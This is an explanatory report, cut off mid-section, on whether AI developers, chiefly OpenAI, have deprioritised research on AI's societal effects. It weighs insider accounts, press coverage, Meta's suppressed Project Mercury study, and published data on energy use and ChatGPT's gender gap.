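# Do AI developers deprioritise societal-impact research, and how can changes in their research agendas be monitored?

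## What societal-impact research is, and what it means to deprioritise it

Societal-impact research studies how AI systems in use affect people and institutions, including their effects on jobs, inequality, the environment, users' wellbeing and public debate. Universities, governments and charities do some of this work, as do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2025 and 2026, former employees and reporters said that developers, OpenAI above all, had dropped or held back some of this research because the results might look bad. The companies dispute this or explain it differently. Who is right depends partly on what counts as societal-impact research and as cutting it back, and neither definition is obvious.

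### What the research covers

No official standard defines which effects the field covers. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) provides one list that later researchers have built on. Its authors work at universities, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper defines social impact as any effect a system has on people or society, whenever it occurs, and concentrates on harms that are already measurable.

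Seven of their categories concern a model before anyone puts it to a particular use: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, performance that differs between groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Five more concern people and society: trust and autonomy (including overreliance on a model's answers), inequality and violence, the concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider environment. The same subject can appear in both groups. For example, researchers can test a model for bias by counting stereotypes in its answers, but it is much harder to study whether employers who use that model turn away more applicants from a minority.

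*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) audited what developers report in only the seven model-level categories, because a developer can often assess those without knowing how people will use the model. That is a sensible choice for an audit, but a company could score well on all seven and still have abandoned every study of employment.

Safety research, a neighbouring field, tries to make models behave as intended and to prevent severe misuse or accidents. A safety researcher might test whether a model would help a hacker attack a power grid, or whether a model that has the correct answer gives its overseers a convincing false one. The agenda that Anthropic (2026) published for the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research body, includes two societal-impact questions of a different kind. One is how people will reach senior roles if AI takes over the tasks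 of paralegals and junior analysts. The other is what happens to a population's beliefs and writing style when much of it consults the same few models. The safety examples involve a problem with the model or its user, whereas these societal effects can arise when the model works exactly as designed and every user is content, and they appear only across many users.

Developers draw the boundary between safety research and societal-impact research in different places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harms from very capable AI. It covers only misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intent) and leaves aside "structural risks", which are harms that arise among many people, organisations and systems and that no change to a single system would have prevented. An earlier paper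 by Google DeepMind researchers, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), treats effects on society, the economy and the natural environment as one layer of safety evaluation. This difference does not establish that company policy changed, since the scope of one paper is not a company's research agenda. Anthropic's *Research* page lists the Alignment and Interpretability teams separately from Economic Research and Societal Impacts. The Frontier Red Team, which studies how models affect cybersecurity and biosecurity, also has its own entry there, but Anthropic has placed it in the Institute alongside the economists.

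Anyone who counts papers must first decide whether safety research counts as societal-impact research. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) counts safety as societal research, along with fairness, privacy, healthcare and misinformation. Under that definition, a company that closed its economics team and doubled its alignment team could show a rise in societal research.

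### Why the developers' own research matters

Without help from developers, outsiders can survey workers, read employment statistics and put thousands of test questions to a released model to look for bias. But they lack usage data, a company's records of who uses its AI products and for what. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says they also lack reports of safety incidents, the data developers use to adjust their models, and the results of internal tests. Researchers can ask people in a survey whether they rely on a chatbot when they are lonely, but the logs show how often they do it, at what hour, and what the chatbot replied.

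Outside researchers also lack energy records. To estimate a model's footprint, they need at least the amount of computing that went into it, which developers often don't disclose. A developer that rents its machines may lack some of the information too. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power will not reveal the postcode of a data centre. Developers' staff also work with new models before the public can, so they can see some effects early, if only on themselves. Anthropic reports early signs inside the company that software engineering is changing radically.

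*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that most industries have to decide to gather data on the harm their products do, whereas a technology company gathers much of it by running its service. The important decision is therefore whether anyone may analyse the data, and for what purpose. Anthropic treats this as a reason for in-house research, since the Institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that the industry holds the evidence a government might use to regulate it. Both points seem right, and they are compatible.

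### How a study gets lost

Suppose an economist at an AI developer wants to study whether firms that buy the company's AI assistant stop hiring junior analysts. The study could fail to reach the public at several points. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) catalogues such points from the literature on eight industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals and gambling. Companies in these industries prevented research that posed a risk to them, conducted it covertly so that they could abandon it, controlled its design, softened the reporting and suppressed publication. AI is not among the eight industries, so the catalogue can guide where to look but is not evidence of what AI developers do.

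The economist may never propose the study, perhaps because a manager has hinted that the subject is unwelcome, a lawyer has advised against creating documents that a court could later demand, or another question is more interesting to the economist. There is then no record of the missing study inside or outside the company. A research agenda is the set of questions that a team gets people, data and time to answer. An outsider could notice the loss only if the company had published its agenda and the question later disappeared from it. Even that would be weak evidence, because agendas also change for good reasons.

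If the economist does propose it, the company can refuse the staff or the data. The refusal leaves internal records, such as the written proposal, a rejected request for access to the logs, and messages complaining about the decision. The public sees at most an indirect sign, such as a job advertisement that disappears or a researcher who leaves for a university.

Developers can also deprioritise research by stopping a project after it has started. This can happen because a reorganisation splits up the team, early results alarm someone, or a product launch requires the same staff. Unfinished analyses remain on the company's servers, and several colleagues know about them. Outsiders can tell that a project stopped if the team had announced it, registered its design in advance or taken on a university partner, but otherwise they rely on someone who knows about it to tell them.

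A company can finish a study and withhold the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before publication. The researchers call burying internal research perhaps the "least detectable" way for an industry to delay evidence. Research that nobody proposed is probably even harder to detect because, unlike a withheld study, it leaves no report that a leak, a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry could expose.

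Finally, the company may publish the study late or in a softer form. A delay is easy to see if the paper gives the dates of its data. Softening is harder to see, because readers without the draft cannot know what a reviewer cut. They can still see what the researchers measured, for how long, and how strict a statistical test they set before calling an effect real. Each of these design choices can hide a harm without anyone falsifying anything. For example, the economist could count total employment instead of junior hiring, or follow the client firms for three months when those firms plan their hiring a year ahead.

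Public evidence is therefore most plentiful for the end of the research process and almost absent for the beginning. Even if a company's published research shows no sign of interference, outsiders can infer little from it about which questions the company prevented anyone from studying.

Studies also go unpublished where no company has anything to hide. Publication bias, in which favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, is well known in academic research, where "favourable" usually means a clear effect. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 survey experiments whose proposals had passed peer review. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Much of this gap arose because researchers often did not write up null results. A single unpublished study at a developer is therefore weak evidence of suppression.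 A pattern in which reassuring results are published and alarming ones are not would be much better evidence, but establishing it requires a list of all the studies the company conducted.

### Less in number, or less in share

Deprioritising a question means giving it less staff, data, time or permission to publish than before. "Less" can mean a smaller amount or a smaller share of the whole, and the amount can rise while the share falls. Suppose a developer publishes 100 papers in one year, 10 of them on societal impact, and 300 papers a few years later, 15 of them on societal impact. The number of societal-impact papers has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A spokesperson who says the company does more of this research than before and a critic who says its share has halved would both be right.

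The number of papers is the better guide to how much the public is learning. The share is better evidence of the company's priorities, though weaker than critics sometimes assume, because a company that hires two hundred engineers for a new product lowers the share without taking anything away from its economists. There is also an argument for measuring research against the size of the problem. If the number of users has grown tenfold, 15 papers may cover less of what there is to know than 10 did before.

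The share of a company's papers that concern societal impact can also make the company look better than it should. Suppose a company stops publishing technical work for fear of competitors, and its total falls from 100 papers to 40. If its societal-impact papers fall from 10 to 8 over the same period, their share doubles from 10% to 20%. With numbers this small, the departure of two productive researchers could explain the whole drop from 10 to 8. Papers also lag behind the decisions at issue, because a team can go on publishing old work for a year after the company has cut its staff.

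### What else could explain a fall

Some apparent declines in societal-impact research may only reflect which sources are counted. OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, omits work that companies publish on their own websites and contains no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect that material separately. If developers have moved their societal-impact research from papers to blog posts, adding the posts to the count should make the decline disappear. A post may still be worth less than a paper, because it can leave out the methods and doesn't need to be reviewed by anyone outside the company.

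Where the fall in societal-impact research is real, companies are accused of wanting to avoid bad publicity. On the environment, one interviewee told Reuel and colleagues, companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". If that is the motive, whether a study is published should depend on its result. Another possible motive is commercial focus. A company that only pays for research it can use in its products would drop flattering studies as well as damaging ones, and would probably cut back its long-range technical research too. In practice the two motives are hard to distinguish, because bad news also drives away customers.

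Companies may also withhold research to keep it from competitors. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) suggests that companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications as AI research has become more profitable. This could explain why they withhold usage figures, from which a rival could learn which customers and tasks bring in the money, but it doesn't easily explain withholding a study of loneliness among users. If the cause were political pressure, several companies should retreat from the same few topics at about the same time, probably around a change of government. Another interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

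The most defensible reason for a developer to deprioritise societal-impact research is that others can do it better. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. A company might add that nobody would believe its findings about its own product, or that reliable methods do not yet exist for some of these questions. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view and argues that societal-impact research, like safety research, needs close contact with frontier systems. If a developer thinks universities should do the research, it should be willing to give them data, so its willingness to do so is a test of its sincerity. A company that drops the research and doesn't share its logs makes the work harder for everyone.

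These explanations can all be true of the same company, or even the same decision, since a manager may turn down a study for three reasons and write down only one. The evidence for choosing among them comes from insiders and internal documents (including a 2026 report on OpenAI), developers' publications on the disputed subjects, and changes to their teams. Counts of papers help measure the trend. Audits of system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and limits, show what companies choose to disclose.

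## What insiders and internal documents say

The first complaints about OpenAI came from people who were leaving it. Miles Brundage had worked there for more than six years, at first on policy research and later on "AGI readiness", or whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can. He resigned in October 2024 and gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He lacked time for research he thought important. He wanted to be less biased, and to appear less biased, when he wrote about AI policy. He had also told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount of what he thought they needed to do.

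He also found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and its output was reviewed from so many angles. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought a company could reasonably set some limits, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He declined to say which of his reasons mattered most.

Brundage objected to the amount of review OpenAI required before research was released. By late 2024, that review was heavy enough to help drive him, a senior researcher, out of the company. He is a very good witness on this point because he signed his name, described his own experience, and had drafted some of the rules. Journalists later cited his objection as an early sign of the suppression that some of OpenAI's economists complained of, but it is weaker evidence of that. He did not claim that reviewers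 let good news through and stopped bad news, and a company that was equally slow with every paper would have frustrated him just as much.

### The economists' complaint

In the same month, OpenAI's economists moved from Brundage's team to work under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, its first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) announced that Chatterji would lead research on AI's economic effects and help ensure that the benefits spread widely. The two jobs conflict when a study finds that the benefits are small or that some group is missing out.

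In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that, according to four anonymous sources, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham, in September 2025. His résumé shows that he joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024, so he could compare the team before and after Chatterji's arrival. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's summary of the WIRED story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

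People who spoke to WIRED also thought that OpenAI preferred to publicise good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the team also found something less favourable about the same workers and didn't publish it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the complaints in a Slack message to staff after Cunningham left. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", that people expect the company that puts AI into the world to take responsibility for what follows, and that it should therefore build solutions as well as describe problems. WIRED saw Kwon's text but learned of Cunningham's message from people who knew of it, so Kwon's reply is the best-documented part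 of the story. Kwon probably wouldn't have written as he did unless some staff believed that hard subjects had become unwelcome, but his message doesn't show whether they were right.

OpenAI gave a different answer in public. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Both claims could be true without answering the complaint, because a growing team can still drop the projects most likely to embarrass its employer.

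### Five subjects

WIRED's sources described a general reluctance, while *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) gave a list of subjects. The New York Times opinion section first ran this reported essay on 30 April under the headline *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*. Jasmine Sun, a journalist and former product manager at the newsletter company Substack, spent two and a half months on it and interviewed more than 50 people, according to her *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026). Most of the essay is about the fear that AI will leave ordinary workers with no economic leverage, and only two paragraphs concern the research that OpenAI dropped or neglected.

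Their central figure is Chris Lehane, a veteran lobbyist who joined OpenAI in April 2024 and runs its global affairs team, which handles public policy and government relations. By the time of the WIRED story, Chatterji reported to him. Sun wrote that, according to "multiple sources", Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research projects that could produce unflattering results. These included work on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, how ChatGPT guides users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting. Lehane instead promoted concrete benefits, such as the jobs and growth that OpenAI's data centres would bring.

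Sun's wording is careful. "Appeared" means that her sources inferred a pattern from what happened to projects, and perhaps that none of them had seen an instruction. "Could produce" refers to results that might not have existed yet. "Deprioritize" covers anything from cancelling a study to telling its author to finish something else first. Sun doesn't give the number of sources, dates or project names, so readers can't tell whether the environmental study was a finished draft, a dataset or a one-page proposal.

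There is some evidence of work on one of the five subjects. Cunningham's résumé describes research since mid-2024 on AI's short-run and long-run economic impact, and he spent more than a year of that period at OpenAI. Nothing in the résumé suggests that anyone stopped him from doing this research.

### How the claim hardened

A few days after the essay appeared, Saunders wrote in the newsletter *AI Politics 13* that Sun's sources had said Lehane "killed or sidelined" the projects, but Sun had not written that. Saunders also asserted that OpenAI had started the gender study and let it drop, and that it had probably produced long-run forecasts and chosen not to publish them. Sun reported neither, and such forecasts could leak only if OpenAI had made them.

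Saunders acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the studies would have found, and that reasonable researchers might think it premature to forecast the long-run effects of a three-year-old technology. But a reader who skims the newsletter will conclude that OpenAI cancelled five studies.

Cunningham's parting message changed in a similar way. In eWeek's summary, he described a tension between research and advocacy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* left out the tension and reported that he wrote that the team was "pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm". Futurism's *Closed Book* changed this to "propaganda arm". All these articles retold WIRED's story, but someone who found them might think that several newsrooms had confirmed it.

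### A rule about solutions

Sun also quotes an anonymous employee who worked with Lehane. The employee said that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would reply that OpenAI was "not going to release something about a problem until we have a solution". This accusation is more serious than the list of subjects, and it concerns a later stage of research, when the papers already existed and OpenAI was deciding whether to release them.

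Lehane described his approach differently when he spoke to Sun on the record in March 2026. He said he wanted the economists on his team to inform public policy, not conduct "niche" academic research: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

A manager could hold both views, but Lehane's reason fits the five subjects badly. Research on environmental impact is highly applied. A state legislator deciding who should pay for the power lines to a data centre would want to know how much electricity OpenAI uses. Saunders notes that legislators in five US states passed bills on such costs in 2025 without companies' internal data. A government planning to teach people to use AI would want to know whether women or rural users were being left behind. Long-run forecasting sounds more theoretical, but OpenAI's own policy proposals depend on assumptions about AI's long-run effects on jobs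 and growth. Perhaps Lehane thought that outsiders could study these questions, or that a small team had more urgent work. Sun's essay doesn't make clear whether Lehane was responding to the list or describing his general approach.

The alleged rule resembles what Kwon had told staff some months earlier, but it is much stricter. Kwon wanted OpenAI to work on solutions as well as discuss hard subjects, while the employee described a condition that a paper had to meet before release. Such a condition is normal and often sensible in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, so that criminals can't exploit the flaw before it is fixed. That reason doesn't apply to the news that women use ChatGPT less than men, which nobody can exploit. Security researchers also set a deadline, whereas a rule that made publication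 wait for a solution would in practice hold back some findings for good, such as a fall in the hiring of junior analysts, which OpenAI can't solve by itself.

OpenAI has since published a white paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. Its proposals include a 32-hour working week, higher taxes on capital gains and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Sun found it vague about how any of this would happen, and a spokesperson declined to name legislation that the company supports. Still, these are solutions to job losses and inequality, so outsiders now have a way to test the rule. If OpenAI was holding back papers on those problems only because it had no solutions to offer, it could now release them.

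### What the people involved have said since

Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), an unfinished essay from April 2026, he argued that machines able to do every human task would change the economy faster than anything in history. He doesn't discuss why he left OpenAI, but he says he used to argue there that artificial labour might not be worth an enormous amount, because employers spend fairly little on workers they hire over the internet. Since he once took the less dramatic side, at least on this question, it is harder to dismiss his complaint about advocacy as that of an alarmist whose predictions his employer was tired of hearing. His frustration may have had more to do with research standards than with any particular frightening result.

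Zoë Hitzig, who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with Cunningham, Chatterji and others, has also left OpenAI. She resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, so her departure is not further evidence that the company stifled its economists' research. She feared that OpenAI might use people's private confessions to manipulate them.

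OpenAI has opened an Economic Research Exchange, which supports selected outside economists in what OpenAI describes as bold, independent inquiry. Chatterji has continued to present the company's view of jobs. *AI会带来失业？*, by 杨 for a Chinese financial news site, reports that he told the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra in 2026 that the mass job losses many people feared had not appeared, even in software development. Researchers at the central bank had also said that year that they saw no sign of large-scale layoffs because of AI, so an independent economist could have told the audience the same, though critics will see his remarks as advocacy for the company.

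### What Meta's internal documents add

All the evidence so far depends on what people remember, infer or choose to tell a journalist. Internal documents can show what a company knew at the time and how its staff discussed it. The best recent examples come from Meta, though they concern its social media and virtual-reality products, not its AI models.

US school districts are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a newly unredacted filing in which the districts' lawyers quoted documents that Meta had to hand over. The documents described Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. The researchers had people stop using Facebook, and those who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

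According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. Internally, it said that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies' silence about what they knew about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had stopped the study because the study's method was flawed.

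Stone's objection has some substance. People given a sugar pill in a drug trial don't know it, but people who give up Facebook know they have given it up. If they have read for years that Facebook makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and so report that they do. Academic researchers face the same difficulty and publish anyway. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in how they said they felt. The flaw was a reason to design a better study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, or measured something less open to suggestion, such as sleep, but according to the plaintiffs it stopped the research instead.

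Lawyers trying to win a case chose which sentences the filing quotes, and the underlying documents were not public when Reuters reported on them. A fuller record might show that Meta's researchers had other reasons for stopping. Even so, the filing establishes that a particular study took place, that it produced an unwelcome result, and that staff argued about whether to believe it. Nobody has established comparable facts about OpenAI.

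Two months earlier, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, both former Meta researchers, had testified to a US Senate subcommittee about children's safety in virtual reality. The Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress internal documents and accused Meta's lawyers of screening, editing and sometimes vetoing research on the subject. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual world. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the recording deleted.

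Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, which could explain the deletion. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. That figure doesn't show how many studies Meta refused, or what its lawyers removed from those it allowed. Friedlander's statement that OpenAI's economic research had expanded leaves similar questions open.

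### From social media to AI

Meta's case shows that a large technology company can have the data and staff to produce a result and still keep it to itself. OpenAI could run similar studies without outsiders knowing, for example by asking some users to give up ChatGPT for a week or by comparing users who received different versions of it.

For most of Sun's five subjects, however, a company could not run an experiment quite like Project Mercury. Meta's experiment worked because it measured individual people's moods, which can change within days. No company can make half of a country's law firms give up AI for ten years. A study of AI and employment would more likely produce an ambiguous estimate with wide margins of error. A manager could have legitimate reasons not to publish it, since research that finds economic harm will often look weak and will sometimes be weak.

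The public learned of Project Mercury through litigation, but that route may also be closed for much of this work. The school districts got Meta's documents because they could claim that its products had injured children. Families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of ChatGPT users, and those cases could reveal internal research on users' wellbeing. But it is hard to imagine who could sue over an unpublished comparison of urban and rural users.

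In December 2020 Reuters reported, based on internal messages and interviews, that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. A senior manager had told researchers who wrote a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint five years later. In Google's case, there is written evidence that managers asked researchers to soften their work, but this is not evidence about OpenAI.

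### How much weight the accounts can bear

WIRED had four anonymous sources. Sun had "multiple" sources for her list and one employee for the alleged rule. Adding these together would be a mistake, because OpenAI's economists and their close colleagues are a limited group, and the same few people may have spoken to both journalists. Even if the sources were all different people, they worked together and presumably discussed what was happening, so their accounts may go back to the same two or three incidents. Still, two journalists working about five months apart heard compatible stories, which is some corroboration.

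None of Sun's named sources confirms the list. She quotes two former OpenAI employees by name. Hitzig talks about why companies copy one another's layoffs, and Steven Adler, who worked on safety, talks about competition in the industry and OpenAI's policy proposals. Either might know about the dropped research, but Sun doesn't quote them on it.

Many of the people Sun talked to wanted the story told. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview for Truex, she said that people at AI companies and investment firms had urged her to write about jobs because they were very worried and their employers restricted what they could say. She told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, that the essay grew partly out of hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier developers, some of them friends. Such people have good access, but they are also more likely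 than their colleagues to think that a rejected study would have found something alarming, and researchers who lose funding for a project rarely conclude that it was uninteresting.

On-the-record statements are biased the other way, towards optimism. Sun noticed that people in the industry were gloomy about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists" when she turned on her microphone. Current staff have salaries and often valuable shares to protect, and one of Sun's sources, who had worked at two frontier developers, feared professional retaliation. That risk became more vivid in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the episode as a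 sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The firings came too late to explain why WIRED's or Sun's sources stayed anonymous, and they concerned safety rather than economics, but any economist now thinking of talking to a journalist will have heard about them.

Even an honest and well-placed insider sees only part of a decision. An economist who knows that a manager turned down a proposal may also know the reason the manager gave, but is much less likely to know what the lawyers advised, whether the privacy team objected to the data, or which other proposals the manager turned down that week. Lehane would know more of this, but he has an obvious interest in presenting the decision favourably.

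The accounts also cover one team at OpenAI in detail and Google DeepMind hardly at all. A company whose staff are loyal, frightened or content will produce few leaks, whatever it does with its research. Sun, who had talked to both OpenAI and Anthropic, found Anthropic's researchers "less afraid to highlight the bad alongside the good". That is a fair impression, but she was comparing what Anthropic had published with what people told her OpenAI had not published.

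OpenAI has probably made unflattering economic research harder to publish than flattering research. Four people told WIRED so, an employee described a rule that would have that effect, and the executives who replied defended a preference for solutions and applied work without showing that unflattering findings were still published. It is much less certain that OpenAI stopped work on all five of Sun's subjects, or that it has finished but unpublished studies of any of them. Outsiders can at least compare her list with what OpenAI has published on each subject.

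## What developers have published on the disputed subjects

Since Chris Lehane joined OpenAI in April 2024, the company has published a good deal about the gender gap in ChatGPT use, much less about AI's environmental impact, and a study of jobs that looks only a few years ahead. This record contradicts the strongest versions of the claim that OpenAI dropped research on these subjects. It is less conclusive about the weaker versions, because a company can release a figure without doing the study that people wanted, and can have innocent reasons for releasing nothing.

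### Environmental impact

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, or what an oven uses in a little over a second, and roughly a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. He gave the figures in a parenthesis in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), and did not explain what he had counted. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* on his own blog, welcomed a real number to set against much higher estimates but noted that it left a lot out.

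Two months later, Google published a full study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The researchers measured the power drawn by the app's machines, including idle ones kept ready for extra traffic, added the electricity used for cooling and power conversion, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips used only 58% of the energy. When the researchers counted just the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the figure for the same product in the same month fell to 0.10 watt-hours. A company could honestly publish either number, and outsiders can't tell which method was used for Altman's figure.

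Google's study leaves out the training of the models, which the researchers put off to future work, as well as users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. It reports the median energy per prompt, which doesn't reflect how much energy the small number of most demanding prompts use, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would understate the total. The emissions figure takes into account the clean electricity Google buys under contract, which lowers the company's rate from 345 to 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Without that adjustment, the 0.03 grams per prompt would be about 0.09. The water figure includes the water evaporated to cool Google's data centres but not the water power stations use to generate the electricity.

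The French developer Mistral worked with France's environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4 on a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model, and in July 2025 reported the environmental effects of a 400-token reply (about 300 words). Elsworth and colleagues quote the results for emissions and water but give no electricity figure for the model.

| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
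| Published | June 2025 | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| Unit | "Average" ChatGPT query | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token reply |
| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | – |
| Greenhouse gases (CO₂ equivalent) | – | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.32 mL | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Method | Not explained | Explained in detail | Peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment |

Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's. Google may well run its models more efficiently, but the table can't be used to rank the companies, because life-cycle assessments like Mistral's usually also count effects outside the data centre, such as those of making the hardware.

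OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, those messages would need about 37 megawatts around the clock. This rough estimate omits training and business customers.

Altman's figure is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's environmental research went ahead. An engineer could have calculated it in an afternoon from total electricity use and a count of queries, or it could have come from a long internal study with results on training or on data centres in dry regions that OpenAI chose not to release. OpenAI (2025) has also promoted a newsletter issue on "energy use myths around AI", a phrase that suggests it saw the subject at least partly as one of public misunderstanding.

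Even Google's much better study came out at a convenient time for the company. Its researchers reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so the same measurement in May 2024 would have given about 8 watt-hours, more than most of the outside estimates they set out to correct. Google did disclose the fall, which lets readers calculate the earlier figure, and it may have needed the year to build its measuring system. But because it published its first measurement only after the figure had fallen, it gave the public little help while the figure was high.

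### Users' gender

OpenAI has published far more about gender. Chatterji and colleagues compared the first names of about 1.1 million ChatGPT users around the world with public lists of masculine and feminine names. They excluded names that were missing from the lists, marked as ambiguous, or classified differently by different lists. Among the remaining active users, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's summary reports that the share of users with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

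Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) pointed out that this method can indicate broad trends but doesn't accurately measure usage by gender. It works better for changes over time than for levels, since a name that the lists misclassify one year will probably be misclassified the next. Even the trend could mislead if ChatGPT grows fastest in countries whose names the lists often misclassify. A fall from 80% to 48% is too large for such errors to explain, but the claim that women now slightly outnumber men is much less certain.

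OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals, which launched in February 2026 with a report on India. By late October, OpenAI had extended the data to September 2026. The *Signals individual data* page covers what people use ChatGPT for, at work and elsewhere, and breaks usage down by age, country and type of first name. Anyone can download the data and reuse it with attribution. OpenAI aggregates the figures, delays their release and uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person is in the data.

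Some of what OpenAI released was unflattering. *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a "measurable gender gap" remained in India, where a little under 60% of users had typically masculine names. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) listed Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali as the countries where masculine names dominated most. Both publications are labelled as global affairs, the team that Lehane runs, so it is hard to maintain that he would let nobody publish on the gender gap.

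Saunders wrote that OpenAI had let its gender study drop, but he seems to have overlooked this work, since the 2025 paper and the India report had both appeared before his newsletter. Sun's more careful claim, that Lehane's team "appeared to deprioritize" such studies, could still be right. Her sources may have been thinking of 2024, when the gender gap was wide. OpenAI published its figures on the gap after they had improved, as Google did with its energy study. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since Chatterji joined only in the autumn of 2024 and a paper of this size takes time.

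Her sources may also have had a more ambitious study in mind. Counting users with feminine names doesn't explain why women were slower to start, or show whether they gain as much from ChatGPT at work. The published data can't answer the second question well because they cover only plans that individuals manage. If employers bought ChatGPT mainly for their engineers, a gap could persist at work even if the consumer figures showed none.

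The evidence on what men and women do with ChatGPT is also mixed. Chatterji and colleagues found that users with feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, and those with masculine names more about technical help. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that none of its gender differences in topic remained significant after statistical correction. That is a reason not to base policy on the differences, although it doesn't establish that men and women use ChatGPT in the same way.

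### City and countryside

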